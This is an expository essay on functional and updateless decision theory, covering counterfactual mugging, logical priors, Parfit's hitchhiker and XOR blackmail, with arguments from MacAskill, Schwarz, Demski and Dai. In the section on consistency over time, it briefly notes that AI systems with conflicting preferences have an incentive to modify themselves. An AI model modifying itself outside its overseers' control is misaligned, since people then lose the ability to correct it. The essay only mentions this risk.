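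Some of Yudkowsky and Soares's everyday applications seem to go further than this. In one, ten people each get $1,000,000 if all ten pay $1,000 to vote, and FDT agents vote because they know the others will reason the same way. In another, an agent goes to the gym today because her decision next week will be similar. But the ten voters each have their own beliefs, and next week's agent will have an extra week of memories. These differences may not matter, but the formula gives no way to tell which differences do.

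The same gap appears in the prisoner's dilemma. Soares and Fallenstein think it prudent to cooperate with an opponent who is guaranteed to match your act 90% of the time. With their payoffs, cooperating would be worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and defecting 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2, and cooperating would be better whenever the match rate is above 75%. An FDT agent can use these calculations if her opponent runs her function with a 10% chance of error. If the two match because they grew up in the same town, she needs another reason to think that her opponent's act depends on her function's output.

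*A critique of functional decision theory* (MacAskill 2019) objects that a predictor in Newcomb's problem need not run the agent's algorithm or anything like it. She might know only that Scots tend to one-box and the English tend to two-box, or she might go by how the agent has behaved before. On the natural reading, an FDT agent then treats the correlation as merely statistical and takes both boxes. MacAskill thinks most ways of predicting people are like this. If he is right, FDT recommends two-boxing in most versions of the problem that was meant to motivate it.

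Abram Demski replied under MacAskill's post, agreeing that FDT seems to two-box more often than one would like. But he suggested that the agent's decision might still be linked to those of some other Scots. Suppose she is one of the 10% of Scots who read a certain fairy tale as children, and she two-boxes partly because of it. If her function had returned "one-box", the others who read it might have one-boxed too, though they may be too few to change the prediction. Demski added that perhaps FDT's supporters should be content to two-box against such a crude predictor. MacAskill had anticipated this last reply, and thought the case for one-boxing didn't seem to depend on how the predictor makes her predictions.

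He also objects that no sharp line separates a lesion from a predictor. In a series of physical processes, each slightly more like an agent making a prediction than the one before, FDT's advice must at some point flip from two-boxing to one-boxing, and it seems implausible that so small a change could matter so much. Demski replies that all expected utility theories have such jumps. A tiny change can reverse the ranking of two options worth 1 and 0.999, and CDT's advice can flip in the same way when the agent is unsure what causes what.

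The expected payoffs support him. Suppose an agent in Newcomb's problem gives probability r to the graph in which the prediction depends on her function, and 1 − r to a graph in which it doesn't. One-boxing beats two-boxing by $980,000 × r − $1,000. This advantage shrinks smoothly as r falls, and she one-boxes as long as r is above about 0.1%. But this helps only if there is something for her to be uncertain about, which MacAskill also doubts.

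### Judging the choice or the chooser

Yudkowsky and Soares's main argument for FDT is that its followers end up with more utility. Schwarz replies that this depends on what we compare. In one of his cases, a blackmailer threatens to reveal an indiscretion that would ruin a man unless he pays $1, once. The blackmailer is very good, though not perfect, at predicting who will pay. An FDT agent refuses, because people whose decision function returns "refuse" rarely get blackmailed. Schwarz finds this insane: "You are being blackmailed. Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." Among people facing the demand, those who pay do better. FDT agents do better only if we also count how rarely they face it, which means assessing a type of agent rather than a choice.

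Even if we assess types of agent, Schwarz thinks FDT agents aren't guaranteed to win, because someone might punish them for being FDT agents. He would also rather build a CDT agent who cares about other people. In his prisoner's dilemma, two clones each get one year in prison if both stay silent and five years if both confess. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten years. A prisoner who cares about her clone's sentence as much as her own adds the two together. If the clone stays silent, the sentences total two years if she stays silent too and ten if she confesses. If the clone confesses, the total is ten either way. So she stays silent while still following CDT. She would still two-box in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz says such situations almost never arise.

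Caring about others is a good way to get cooperation, but it changes the problem. Someone who only wants to shorten her own prison sentence still needs to know what to do.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer the worry about punishment by claiming an advantage for FDT only in "fair" problems, where the outcome depends on how the agent behaves in the problem at hand and not on how she reaches her decision. Newcomb's problem counts as fair on this account because the predictor rewards anyone who predictably takes one box, whatever their reasons. They report finding no intuitively fair problem in which FDT loses to a rival, but they admit that they cannot define fairness precisely. If someone punishes everybody who acts as a copy of a particular FDT agent would act, for example, the penalty depends only on behaviour, yet that agent always loses and a CDT agent may not. Schwarz adds that a causal decision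 theorist will call Newcomb's problem itself unfair, because the payoff depends partly on what is already in the box.

Schwarz also describes a case in which FDT agents seem to do badly even as a type. A man is deciding whether to have children. He is sure that it would make him miserable, but he would rather be miserable than not exist, and he believes his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably never have been born. So he has children and is miserable, while a CDT agent in his position stays childless and happy. A commenter on Schwarz's post objected that the story cannot be consistent all the way back, since some first ancestor had no such father. Schwarz replied that he meant the link between father and son to be probable, not certain, and that he could see no meaningful statistical sense in which FDT agents do better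 here. The case is a difficulty for anyone who defends FDT purely by its results. It arises partly because father and son share a function, and partly because the son weighs the chance of not existing even though he knows he exists.

In the same exchange, Schwarz accepted that purely selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population. He prefers to ask which theory gives better results over a wide range of decision problems, however those problems came about, though he concedes that he can't prove this is the right test. To apply the test, we must first decide what belongs to the problem. If the copy's act is part of the problem, we hold it fixed and defecting wins by one point, but if the problem includes only the fact that the other player is a copy, cooperating wins by one point. CDT and FDT differ on which scores to compare, so comparing scores can't settle the dispute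 between them.

MacAskill suggests that a causal decision theorist can say both that defecting is the right act and that a cooperator is the right sort of person to be, if being one has good effects. Demski answers that "the output of the algorithm given these inputs" is just as legitimate to evaluate. He also points out that CDT and EDT agents who could pick a decision procedure for future problems would often pick FDT over their own, while an FDT agent would keep FDT. Some causal decision theorists accept this about CDT and see nothing wrong with it.

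### Which function is the agent computing?

An FDT agent needs to know where else her function is running. MacAskill argues that there may be no fact about this. He imagines two calculators that are identical except that the foreign one shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one doesn't. The foreign calculator may compute the negative of each answer. Or the sign may mean "positive" where that calculator comes from, in which case both run the same algorithm in different notations. The physical facts are the same under both descriptions. If the choice between them depends only on our interpretation, then so does whether a predictor has run the agent's algorithm, and therefore whether the agent should one-box.

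The example may be weaker than the objection. Whichever way we read the minus sign, the foreign display is a fixed transformation of the familiar one, so both would be different if 6288 + 1048 had a different value. An agent choosing between one box and two needs to know whether the prediction would differ if her output did, and she can know this without deciding whether the predictor's notation matches hers.

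MacAskill raises a more troubling version of the problem. On most accounts of computation, a physical system computes something if some mapping takes its physical states to the steps of the computation. There are a great many such mappings, so a great many systems count as computing many different things. Under one of these mappings, part of the US economy might happen to match the agent's decision function. She would then have to imagine a different economy whenever she imagined a different output, and the economic difference could outweigh the $1,000 and the $1,000,000. FDT needs a principled way to exclude accidental matches, and Yudkowsky and Soares don't supply one.

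Demski concedes that this is a big challenge and agrees that a satisfactory account must exclude the economy. In partial defence, he says that an agent of roughly this kind is well defined in some simplified formal models. He adds that a Bayesian already accepts that the probabilities in a decision problem are partly subjective, and she could treat logical dependences the same way. He admits that more indeterminacy is still worse than less.

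His other defence is that we need facts about computation anyway. Many people think that whether an organism is suffering depends on what its brain computes, not on what the brain is made of. If no fact settles what a physical system computes, that view faces the same problem, so people who hold it have good reason to expect that a solution exists. A causal decision theorist who doesn't hold it can still compare acts without solving the problem.

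## What changes when options are valued from the prior?

An agent who follows Wei Dai's UDT 1.0 chooses an output of her algorithm, as TDT and FDT agents do, but she uses her prior to value each output. In most decisions this doesn't change what she does, but in a few it leads her to hand over money after learning that she will get nothing in return.

### World programs

In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai asks what would follow if the agent's algorithm S returned one string Y instead of another on the input X. Any program that calls S on X as a subroutine will receive Y, and someone who knows the rest of the program can trace what happens next. The choice of Y also affects programs that never call S but contain a different subroutine that always gives the same output as S, or one that returns only the first bit of S's output.

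The physical universe then counts as one more program, with S running somewhere inside it. The agent may not know which program her universe corresponds to, so she works with a list of candidates, the *world programs*. Dai's rule has four ingredients:

- a list of world programs ⟨P₁, P₂, …⟩
- an execution history Eᵢ for each program, which is a full record of how it runs
- a utility function U over whole vectors of histories ⟨E₁, E₂, …⟩
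- a "mathematical intuition" that gives, for each possible output Y, a probability distribution P_Y over those vectors

The agent returns the output

Y* = argmax over Y of Σ P_Y(⟨E₁, E₂, …⟩) · U(⟨E₁, E₂, …⟩)

where the sum runs over all the vectors. She needs probabilities here even if every program is deterministic, because she hasn't worked out how they all run. Dai left the inside of the mathematical intuition as an open problem.

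McAllister writes the same quantity as

EU_X(Y) = Σ over E of M(X, Y, E) · U(E)

E is now a vector of histories, and M(X, Y, E) is the probability that the programs would run in that way if the algorithm returned Y on input X. For each pair of X and Y, these probabilities add up to 1.

X appears inside M only to identify which output the agent is choosing. "S returns Y on input X" can be true in a world where S never receives X, and such worlds stay in the sum at full weight.

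Dai also shows where the prior over worlds goes. If the agent's preferences about one program don't depend on what happens in another, her utility function splits into a probability p for each program and a separate utility u for its history:

U(⟨E₁, E₂, …⟩) = Σᵢ p(Pᵢ) · uᵢ(Eᵢ)

The agent starts with the weights p, and no input changes them. She still chooses only one output at a time, which causes problems when her outputs on different inputs have to be coordinated.

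### Counterfactual mugging

The usual test of updateless choice comes from Vladimir Nesov's LessWrong post *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, an honest and very reliable predictor, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives her $10,000, but only if it predicts that she would have paid the $100 when asked. She first hears about all this after the toss, when Omega tells her that the coin landed tails and asks for the money.

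Dai swapped Nesov's labels, so that the agent loses on heads instead of tails, and gave her a starting balance of $100. His world program takes the coin's result and does the following.

1. It sets the balance to $100.
2. On heads, it calls S with the input "heads". If S returns "give $100", it subtracts $100 from the balance.
3. On tails, it runs Omega's prediction procedure to find out what S would return on the input "heads". If the prediction is "give $100", it adds $10,000.

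On tails, nobody tells the agent that the coin landed heads. But her output for that input still matters, because Omega predicts it. With a perfect predictor, the sums are:

| | Heads | Tails | Value by the prior | Value after updating on heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | $0 | $10,100 | $5,050 | $0 |
| Refuse | $100 | $100 | $100 | $100 |

A UDT 1.0 agent pays, because paying is better by $4,950 on average when she gives each side of the coin its prior probability of 1/2, whereas an agent who updates on heads refuses.

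The first shift, from acts to outputs, isn't enough to make an agent pay. A TDT agent can see that the prediction depends on her algorithm's output. But she has conditioned on heads, so she gives no weight to tails, the only case in which the prediction earns her anything. She therefore refuses to pay, as CDT and EDT agents do.

Omega doesn't have to be a good predictor for the UDT 1.0 agent to pay. Let a be the probability that Omega predicts "pay" if her output is to pay, and b the probability that it predicts "pay" if her output is to refuse. Then:

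- Paying is worth ½ × 0 + ½ × (100 + 10,000a) = 50 + 5,000a
- Refusing is worth ½ × 100 + ½ × (100 + 10,000b) = 100 + 5,000b

Paying is better when 5,000(a − b) is more than 50. This requires a − b to be more than 0.01, so paying has to raise the chance of a "pay" prediction by more than one percentage point. If Omega is equally reliable about payers and refusers, it only needs to be right more than 50.5% of the time. If the prediction is unrelated to her output, a and b are equal, and she keeps her $100.

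### Learning from an urn without updating

Dai's second example shows why an agent who never updates can still behave as though she learns. An urn contains five red and five white balls. Someone draws them one at a time without replacement, and before each draw the agent states a probability that the next ball will be red. Her score is the base-2 logarithm of the probability she gave to the colour that came up, so confident mistakes lower it sharply. The world program takes a number that picks one of the 10! (3,628,800) possible orders of the balls. Before each draw, it calls S on the list of colours drawn so far.

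Suppose the input is a list with one entry, "red". The agent has to choose the number r that S returns on this input, and she keeps every order of the balls in her sum, including those that begin with white. But S receives this input only in the half of the orders that begin with red, so r affects her score only there. In 4/9 of those orders the second ball is also red. The part of her expected score that depends on r is therefore

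½ · [4/9 · log₂ r + 5/9 · log₂(1 − r)]

which is largest when r = 4/9. A Bayesian who updated on the first ball would give the same answer, because four of the nine remaining balls are red. The ½ in front is the prior probability of seeing a red ball first. Updating would remove it, but it multiplies everything in the brackets, so it makes no difference to which r is best.

The same reasoning works for every other list of colours, so S does best if it always returns the fraction of the remaining balls that are red. In the sample run in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, the first four predictions are 0.5, 0.444, 0.375 and 0.429, and the final score is −7.98. Any order of colours would give the same total, because all 252 possible orders are equally likely and log₂(1/252) is −7.98. Dai adds that S could approximate the right predictions without any deduction, by generating random functions from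 histories to predictions and keeping one with a high average score.

### When updating makes no difference

Updating makes no difference, as in the umbrella example, as long as the agent's choice doesn't affect what she observes or what happens to her when she observes something else. Both conditions hold for the urn, because her predictions don't affect which balls come out, and what she would say after a red ball doesn't affect her score in runs that begin with white. In counterfactual mugging, her choice doesn't affect the coin, but it does affect how much money she has if it lands tails, which is $10,100 if she would pay on heads and $100 if she would refuse.

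Updating can also make a difference when the agent's choice affects what she observes. *Updateless Decision Theory*, a LessWrong reference page last edited in January 2025, has an example. Alice threatens to hunt Bob down and beat him up if he steals from her. Suppose that she loses 5 units of utility if he steals and another 10 if she carries out the threat. Suppose too that Bob has a 2% chance of stealing from someone who carries out such threats and a 50% chance of stealing from someone who doesn't. By the prior, her expected loss is 0.02 × 15 = 0.3 if she would carry out the threat and 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 if she would let the theft go. But once Bob has stolen, she loses 15 if she carries out the threat and only 5 if she lets the theft go.

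A UDT agent in Alice's position carries out the threat. If Alice would retaliate and Bob doesn't steal, their strategies form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither could do better by changing strategy alone. UDT drops the requirement of "subgame perfection", which game theorists usually use to exclude this equilibrium as irrational. The requirement rules out threats that Alice wouldn't want to carry out when the time came.

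### Paying after the coin has landed

The argument against paying Omega is that the agent already knows the coin landed heads, so she will never get the $10,000 and paying would only make her $100 poorer. Nesov ruled out some simple reasons to pay anyway. The deal is unique, so she has no reputation to build. He also stipulated that, if quantum events split the world into branches, the coin lands the same way in almost all of them, so she can't be paying for a large number of other selves who collect the prize. He left open whether giving up $100 for a purely counterfactual benefit is "an example of winning". One commenter thought it clearly wasn't, because the even chance of winning was gone by the time Omega asked.

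Julian Stastny describes the difficulty more generally in *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* (2023). Acting updatelessly when updating would recommend something else means, at least to a first approximation, doing something "bad by one's current lights". He asks what could persuade a person who wasn't born an updateless agent to act like one. Three of his four routes start from decision-theoretic intuitions the person already has, such as wanting to cause good outcomes, while the fourth requires her to drop them. Defenders of paying have offered several distinct reasons, and an agent can accept some without the others.

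One reason to pay is that the agent would have committed to paying if she could have. Nesov describes a contract with a third party under which she loses $1,000 if she refuses to give Omega the $100. She would pay if she had signed such a contract, but in his problem she can't, because she only learns of the game after the toss. A commenter replied that she should still want to be the sort of person who pays, and that this means paying when Omega asks.

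Whether CDT and EDT agents would commit to paying depends on when they are asked. Suppose Omega predicts the agent's choice by scanning her and running a simulation. According to *Updateless Decision Theory*, a CDT agent would commit to paying only before the scan, just as she would commit to one-boxing only before the prediction. After the scan she would decline, even if she didn't yet know how the coin had landed. An EDT agent would commit at any time before learning how the coin landed, as long as she considered her choice strong evidence of what the simulation does. But neither theory implies that an agent who made no commitment should act as if she had.

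*Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* proposes treating this as a question outside decision theory, where an agent who pays is doing something like cooperating with her past self. This makes paying less strange, since many people think they have reason to stick to their earlier plans. But the past self in Nesov's story had never heard of Omega, so she had no plan to stick to.

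A second reason for paying is consistency over time. *Updateless Decision Theory* compares a CDT or EDT agent in the mugging with somebody who discounts the future hyperbolically. Such a person might value $100 in one week as much as $200 in two weeks, yet clearly prefer the $200 if both dates were a year further away. As the dates approach, her preferences come to conflict with her earlier ones. Similarly, before the toss, a CDT agent could value a device that forced her to pay at up to $4,950, but after seeing heads she would want to switch it off. The page adds that AI systems with such conflicts have an incentive to modify themselves, which is risky.

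The hyperbolic discounter, however, changes her mind merely because time has passed, whereas the agent in the mugging has learned something. It would be odd to call a commuter inconsistent for leaving her umbrella at home after learning that the forecast is dry. But her earlier self would have approved of that change, while the earlier self of someone who refuses Omega would not. The refuser's earlier and later selves therefore conflict, and consistency alone doesn't tell us which of them should give way.

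Another possibility is that the agent cares about worlds other than the one she is in. Dai's formula allows for this directly. The tails run has a weight of 1/2 in her utility function and keeps that weight after she sees heads. She gives up $100 in one run to gain $10,000 in another that matters to her just as much, so paying is worthwhile by her own values.

This is a good reason for anyone with such values, but most people don't seem to have them. Dai raised a related problem in 2023, writing that UDT in effect assumes an agent without "indexical" values, which depend on the agent's own place in the world or among the possible worlds. Humans seem to have indexical values, and it isn't clear what they should do about them under UDT. Someone who cares only about what actually happens can accept all the arithmetic above and still ask why she should use the prior.

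A symmetrical version of the mugging gives a better reason to pay. Whichever way the coin lands, Omega asks for $100, then pays $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid had the coin landed the other way. An agent who updates on the result and treats her answers to heads and tails as independent thinks that paying won't affect the prize, so she refuses either way and gets nothing. A UDT 1.0 agent pays either way and gains $9,900. Because she ends up richer however the coin lands, she doesn't have to care about a world that never came about to have a reason to pay. A two-boxer can still object, as in Newcomb's problem, that Omega is rewarding irrationality.

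### Could the agent be the simulation?

An agent who updates may also decide to pay because she isn't sure whether she is in a simulation. Suppose Omega predicts her choice by running a simulation so accurate that the simulated agent can't tell she is simulated. On tails, the simulated agent sees "heads" and has to decide whether to pay. So when the agent sees "heads", she may assign some probability s to being the simulated agent.

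Paying earns the real agent $10,000 if she is the simulation and costs $100 if she isn't. Paying is therefore better when 10,000s > 100(1 − s), or when s is above about 1%. If s is 1/2, paying is worth ½ × 10,000 − ½ × 100 = $4,950 more than refusing, the same difference as when the options are valued from the prior. *Updateless Decision Theory* notes that CDT and EDT agents who reason like this can reach the same conclusion as UDT agents.

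However, this reason depends on details that don't matter to a UDT 1.0 agent. If Omega makes its prediction by proving a theorem about her algorithm, there may be no simulation that she could be. The reason also requires her to care about the real agent's money when she thinks she may be a simulation.

The number of simulations can also change what an agent chooses. Suppose Omega asks for $101 on heads and offers $100 on tails. By the prior, paying loses 50 cents on average, so a UDT 1.0 agent refuses. Now suppose Omega runs two simulations on tails, and an agent who sees "heads" thinks she is equally likely to be the real agent or either simulation. If she expects all three to give the same answer, she values paying at ⅔ × 100 − ⅓ × 101 = $33, so she pays. Uncertainty about being a simulation therefore can't generally replace valuing options by the prior.

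### Which prior?

Someone who values options by the prior still has to say which probabilities these are. In Nesov's problem, let h be the agent's prior probability of heads. With a perfect predictor, paying on heads changes her expected wealth by 10,000(1 − h) − 100h dollars, which is positive as long as h is below about 99%. If she fixes her prior before the fair coin is tossed, h is 1/2 and she pays. If she fixes it just after seeing the coin land heads, h is close to 1 and she refuses. In both cases she may be updateless about everything that happens afterwards.

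The prior also has to cover predictors that the agent never meets. Commenters on *Counterfactual Mugging* discussed "No-mega", who is as honest as Omega but gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega. Let m and n be the agent's prior probabilities of meeting Omega and No-mega. A disposition to pay Omega is worth $4,950 × m, and a disposition to refuse is worth $10,000 × n. So she should pay only if m is more than about 2.02 times n.

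No-mega still matters when she is standing in front of Omega, because ignoring No-mega for that reason would mean updating on whom she has met. *Does UDT really get counter-factually mugged?* asks why so many people assume that a UDT agent pays. The answer given there is that thought experiments usually specify the prior. A real agent would presumably have a much broader prior, and would pay because she thought muggers were more likely than anti-muggers.

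### A logical coin

Choosing a prior is harder when the outcome depends on a mathematical fact instead of a coin toss. Suppose Omega asks for $100 if the millionth digit of pi is even. If the digit is odd, Omega pays $10,000 to an agent who would have paid if it had been even. Before doing any calculation, the agent gives each possibility a probability of 1/2. By the time Omega asks her for the money, she can calculate that the digit is even, and unlike the result of a coin toss, it could not have been otherwise.

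Under UDT 1.0, whether she pays depends on whether her mathematical intuition can find the digit. The formula never conditions on the input X, so she is updateless about what she observes. But it allows the intuition to use all her computing power, so she can still update on what she works out. If that power isn't enough to find the digit, she gives even and odd equal weight and pays. If it is enough, she gives "even" a probability of 1 and refuses, because paying can only cost her $100.

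In *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012), the LessWrong contributor cousin_it asked whether she should be updateless about both. He imagined an AI that must write a successor, which will then face Omega. The AI can't calculate the digit, but the successor will be able to, and the AI gets any money that results.

1. All that matters about the successor is whether it pays when Omega asks.
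2. Making it pay is equivalent to accepting a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even.
3. The AI gives each a probability of 1/2, so the bet is worth $4,950 to it, and it writes a successor that pays.

When the successor pays, the digit may be as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4. So it seems that the AI should give its successor a permanent "logical prior" over mathematical statements, and that the successor should make sacrifices for copies of itself in logically impossible worlds. Cousin_it found this startling but couldn't see how an AI willing to bet on digits of pi could avoid it.

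One commenter objected that the problem isn't well defined. If the digit is odd, Omega has to work out what the agent would have done after verifying that it was even. But an agent who checked properly would have found that it was odd. Omega could lie to a simulated agent who doesn't check, or imagine that her calculation malfunctioned, but that would be a different question.

Cousin_it liked the suggestion that Omega should predict that the agent would pay when "if the digit is even, the agent pays" has a much shorter proof than "if the digit is even, the agent refuses". But another commenter asked why the agent should lose out if the digit's value happened to have a very short proof. Perhaps a logical coin has to be harder to work out than simple facts about the agent. Nobody would commit in advance to pay if 1 = 1, because they would already know that they would lose.

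In the same discussion, a commenter also objected that learning mathematics isn't like learning how a coin landed. An updateless agent who sees an ordinary coin land learns which of a fixed collection of possible worlds she is in, whereas a calculation can show her that some of those worlds were never possible. If so, the usual argument for keeping their weights doesn't apply, and the commenter leaned towards refusing. The distinction is attractive, but the AI in cousin_it's example would still want a successor that disagrees with it.

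### Setting some knowledge aside

An agent can't set aside all her logical knowledge, because she needs logic to work out what her options are worth. In *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013), Cousin_it looked for a compromise, using ideas he developed there with Paul Christiano. The agent inherits a logical prior from makers who couldn't calculate the digit. She should pay Omega, but she should calculate the digit before taking or refusing an ordinary bet on it.

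They first tried to build the prior by adding mathematical statements to a theory one at a time, checking only for short proofs of a contradiction. This could get stuck if both a statement and its negation led to a short contradiction. In a later attempt that seemed to work, the agent gives weights to several theories, some of which may be inconsistent, and estimates what follows from her choices by sampling proofs in them. For example, one theory might add to ordinary arithmetic the statement that the billionth digit of pi is even, and another might add that it is odd.

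She then chooses a program to run instead of choosing an answer directly, a change Dai had suggested earlier. In an ordinary bet at even odds with a stake of $100, a program that calculates the digit and bets accordingly wins $100 under both theories, while guessing is worth $0 on average, so she runs the program that calculates. In the mugging, a program that calculates the digit and refuses to pay if it is even gets $0 under both theories. A program that pays regardless is worth $4,950, so she runs that one.

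Cousin_it named the result "UDT1.5" to avoid giving a new major version number to something that might turn out to be wrong. It gives the intended answer in both cases, but it makes the agent's choice depend on how much her makers had calculated when they built her. If they had checked the digit the day before, she would refuse to pay, and it is hard to see why that should matter to her once she can calculate the digit herself.

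Ten years later, Dai wrote that it was still unclear how to make the most obvious form of logical updatelessness work. He listed this among seven open problems and said he was no longer sure that UDT was on the right track. He thought this line of work had mainly shown that decision theory is more puzzling than people had realised. He was also worried about "commitment races", in which each agent gains by committing before learning how the others will behave. If agents can also be updateless about logic, they may have a reason to commit before thinking much.

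### Changing one's mind about the prior

An agent who commits early may have bad probabilities, and she may also have failed to think of some possibilities. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023) propose that when she becomes aware of a possibility that would have changed her plan, she revise her prior to include it and then re-evaluate her plan from the revised prior.

For example, suppose an agent has committed to paying Omega and has never thought of No-mega. When she thinks of No-mega, she decides that her prior should have given the two equal probability. Being disposed to refuse is now worth about twice as much as being disposed to pay, so she changes her plan. She does this without conditioning on the coin toss or on having met Omega.

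Revising the prior doesn't remove every uncomfortable result. Suppose Omega comes back every week, asks for another $100 and explains that it is still using the original coin toss. If the coin had landed tails, it would have offered $10,000 each week on the same terms. By the agent's prior, every request is as good a deal as the first, so she keeps paying. After 100 weeks she has lost $10,000 because of a coin she knows landed heads. Once she becomes aware that Omega will keep coming back, she can include this in her prior, but she still gives the coin even odds.

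Strange possibilities can also cause trouble if the agent can't use evidence to dismiss them. Commenters under Abram Demski's *In defense of open minded UDT* (2024) discussed lizards that hand out rewards and punishments in many worlds, perhaps rewarding only those who always refuse counterfactual muggings elsewhere. An agent could give this hypothesis a very low prior probability. Or she could have bounded utilities, which would limit how much the lizards' rewards matter to her, though the commenter who suggested this wasn't sure it would be enough.

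Open-minded agents also need to distinguish a new possibility from new evidence about an old one. If an agent could treat everything she learned as a reason to revise her prior, she would be updating. The coin landing heads is clearly evidence, and No-mega is clearly a new possibility. A proof that the millionth digit of pi is even is harder to classify. The agent can refuse to pay Omega if she counts the proof as a reason to revise her prior, but she has to pay if she counts it as evidence.

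## Does functional decision theory update on what it sees?

An agent who follows Yudkowsky and Soares's 2017 formula for FDT does not update on her observation before evaluating her options. Many descriptions of FDT leave this out, although some of the theory's best-known answers depend on it.

### Where the observation goes

The formula is

FDT(P, G, x) = argmax over a of E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

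Here x is an argument of the function, but the probabilities are not conditioned on it, unlike in the CDT formula. A CDT agent who sees y instead of x conditions on y. An FDT agent keeps the same probabilities and responds, as Yudkowsky and Soares put it, by "changing which node it intervenes upon", from FDT(P, G, x) to FDT(P, G, y).

For this reason, Issa Rice's 2019 comparison classed the formula as updateless. Rice thought the formula gave the same decisions as UDT 1.0 and asked for examples of any problem where the two differ.

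In the paper's worked examples, P has to be the prior. Yudkowsky and Soares write that the agent does not react to observations by conditioning her distribution, and their calculation for a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes includes cases in which the box is empty. Two passages make this harder to see. The expression just before that calculation includes the condition OBS = full. The paper also allows an agent's model of the world to be a probability distribution "updated on her observations thus far". If P were such a distribution, the agent would have updated before she applied the formula, and the missing condition would make no difference.

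They mention only in two footnotes that they prefer to rank policies, because as far as they can tell this matters only in some problems with several agents. Rice's reconstruction of the policy version doesn't condition on the observation either.

### Why accounts of FDT differ

In the abstract of "Cheating Death in Damascus", Levinstein and Soares describe FDT only by the first shift, from acts to outputs. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly use the slogan that FDT is to subjunctive dependence as CDT is to causal dependence. CDT agents update, so a reader could reasonably expect FDT agents to update too.

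MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* similarly describes an FDT agent as one who considers those non-causal correlations that run through her algorithm and otherwise behaves like a CDT agent. A theory that did only this would be close to TDT.

Levinstein and Soares call FDT a generalisation of Dai's updateless decision theory and a successor to TDT, but the new name drops the word "updateless", which adds to the confusion. Soares attributed the change to a disagreement with Dai, in an email that Rob Bensinger, a colleague, posted on LessWrong. The disagreement he described was about the kind of dependence to use, not about whether to update. As Soares remembered it, Dai did not endorse FDT's use of causal-style graphs to work out what follows from an output the agent won't give. Dai hoped instead to condition on the output under logical uncertainty, much as an EDT agent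 conditions on her act. Soares said he had tried to keep FDT general enough to allow for this, and that the disagreement was one reason Dai declined to be a co-author.

The old name could also confuse people. Under MacAskill's post, an employee of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares worked on FDT, recalled being confused by "updatelessness" for a while because it sounded like taking no input from one's environment. Abram Demski wrote in the same discussion that FDT was meant as an umbrella term for MIRI's decision theories and was partly vague by design. He regards UDT as the more concrete theory and mostly defends FDT only where its agents take the actions that are best by UDT's standard. If FDT is an umbrella term, the name doesn't settle whether a given FDT agent updates, so we have to look at the answers Yudkowsky and Soares endorse.

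Three problems in which the agent sees something before choosing can test whether functional decision theory has her update on what she sees. An agent who updates supposes each possible output in turn and counts only the cases in which she sees what she has actually seen. An agent who doesn't update counts every case, weighted by its prior probability.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

In a problem from the philosopher Derek Parfit, an agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers to take her to the city if she will withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over. The driver can't enforce this, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy and leaves behind anyone she expects not to pay. For the agent, dying would be as bad as losing $1,000,000. The agent has now arrived in the city and must decide whether to pay.

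If she updates on having arrived, paying costs her $1,000 and refusing costs nothing, so she refuses. If she doesn't update, the cases in which the driver abandons her still count:

- Paying is worth 0.99 × (−$1,000) + 0.01 × (−$1,000,000) = −$10,990
- Refusing is worth 0.01 × $0 + 0.99 × (−$1,000,000) = −$990,000

Yudkowsky and Soares say she should pay. CDT and EDT agents refuse. If they can foresee this in the desert, they can't honestly promise to pay, so the driver will nearly always leave them there.

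### Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes

In Gary Drescher's version of Newcomb's problem, both boxes are transparent. The predictor put $1,000,000 in box B only if she predicted that the agent, on seeing both boxes full, would leave behind the $1,000 in box A. The agent sees that both are full.

Her choice on seeing a full box may still be worth something if box B turns out to be empty, because she then has another choice to make. Let q be the probability that she would take both boxes on seeing box B empty.

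| On seeing both boxes full | Value with updating | Value without updating |
|---|---|---|
| Take only box B | $1,000,000 | $990,000 + $10q |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $10,010 + $990q |

An agent who updates takes both boxes, as CDT and EDT agents do, while one who doesn't update takes only box B, whatever q is. Yudkowsky and Soares endorse taking only box B even though the agent can see the million. If she would sensibly take the $1,000 on finding box B empty, q is 1 and one-boxing beats two-boxing by $979,010. Paying the driver beats not paying by the same amount.

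They conclude that the two problems are equivalent and that it is inconsistent to pay the driver but take both boxes. They suggest that people may do so because the hitchhiker would be betraying someone who saved her life, while the person facing the boxes only outwits a predictor. But the betrayal could also explain why we approve of paying, without any appeal to decision theory. A two-boxer can say that the hitchhiker ought to keep her promise, and that an agent who cared only about her money would break it.

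Their other arguments concern what an agent would want before looking. CDT and EDT agents would commit to taking one box if they had enough notice. An EDT agent would even pay for a blindfold, because she expects that seeing what is in box B will leave her worse off. Paying to avoid free and accurate information is odd for a rational agent. An FDT agent never does this, because she already acts as she would have committed to act.

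Schwarz replies that whatever is in box B, an agent who can see it does $1,000 better by taking both boxes. He also objects to how Yudkowsky and Soares describe the agent's reasoning. When she supposes that her function returns "two-box" on seeing a full box, she mostly imagines finding the box empty. In those cases she never receives the input "full", so the output she is evaluating doesn't control what she does. Schwarz therefore thinks they can't claim to be asking what would happen if she performed the act, because supposing an act means supposing that it takes place. He recommends that they speak only of what FDT returns. This would fit their formula better, and it makes clear how different an updateless choice of output is from a choice of act.

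### XOR blackmail

In XOR blackmail, a homeowner receives a letter from an honest predictor, who sends it only if either there are no termites and she will pay $1,000, or there are termites and she won't pay. EDT agents pay and CDT agents refuse. Termites would cost the homeowner $1,000,000, and her prior probability of having them is t.

An agent whose function returns "pay" gets the letter only if she has no termites. If t is the probability of termites, an agent who doesn't update on the letter values paying at −$1,000 × (1 − t) − $1,000,000 × t and refusing at −$1,000,000 × t. She therefore refuses, which saves her $990 on average if t is 1%. Yudkowsky and Soares endorse refusing.

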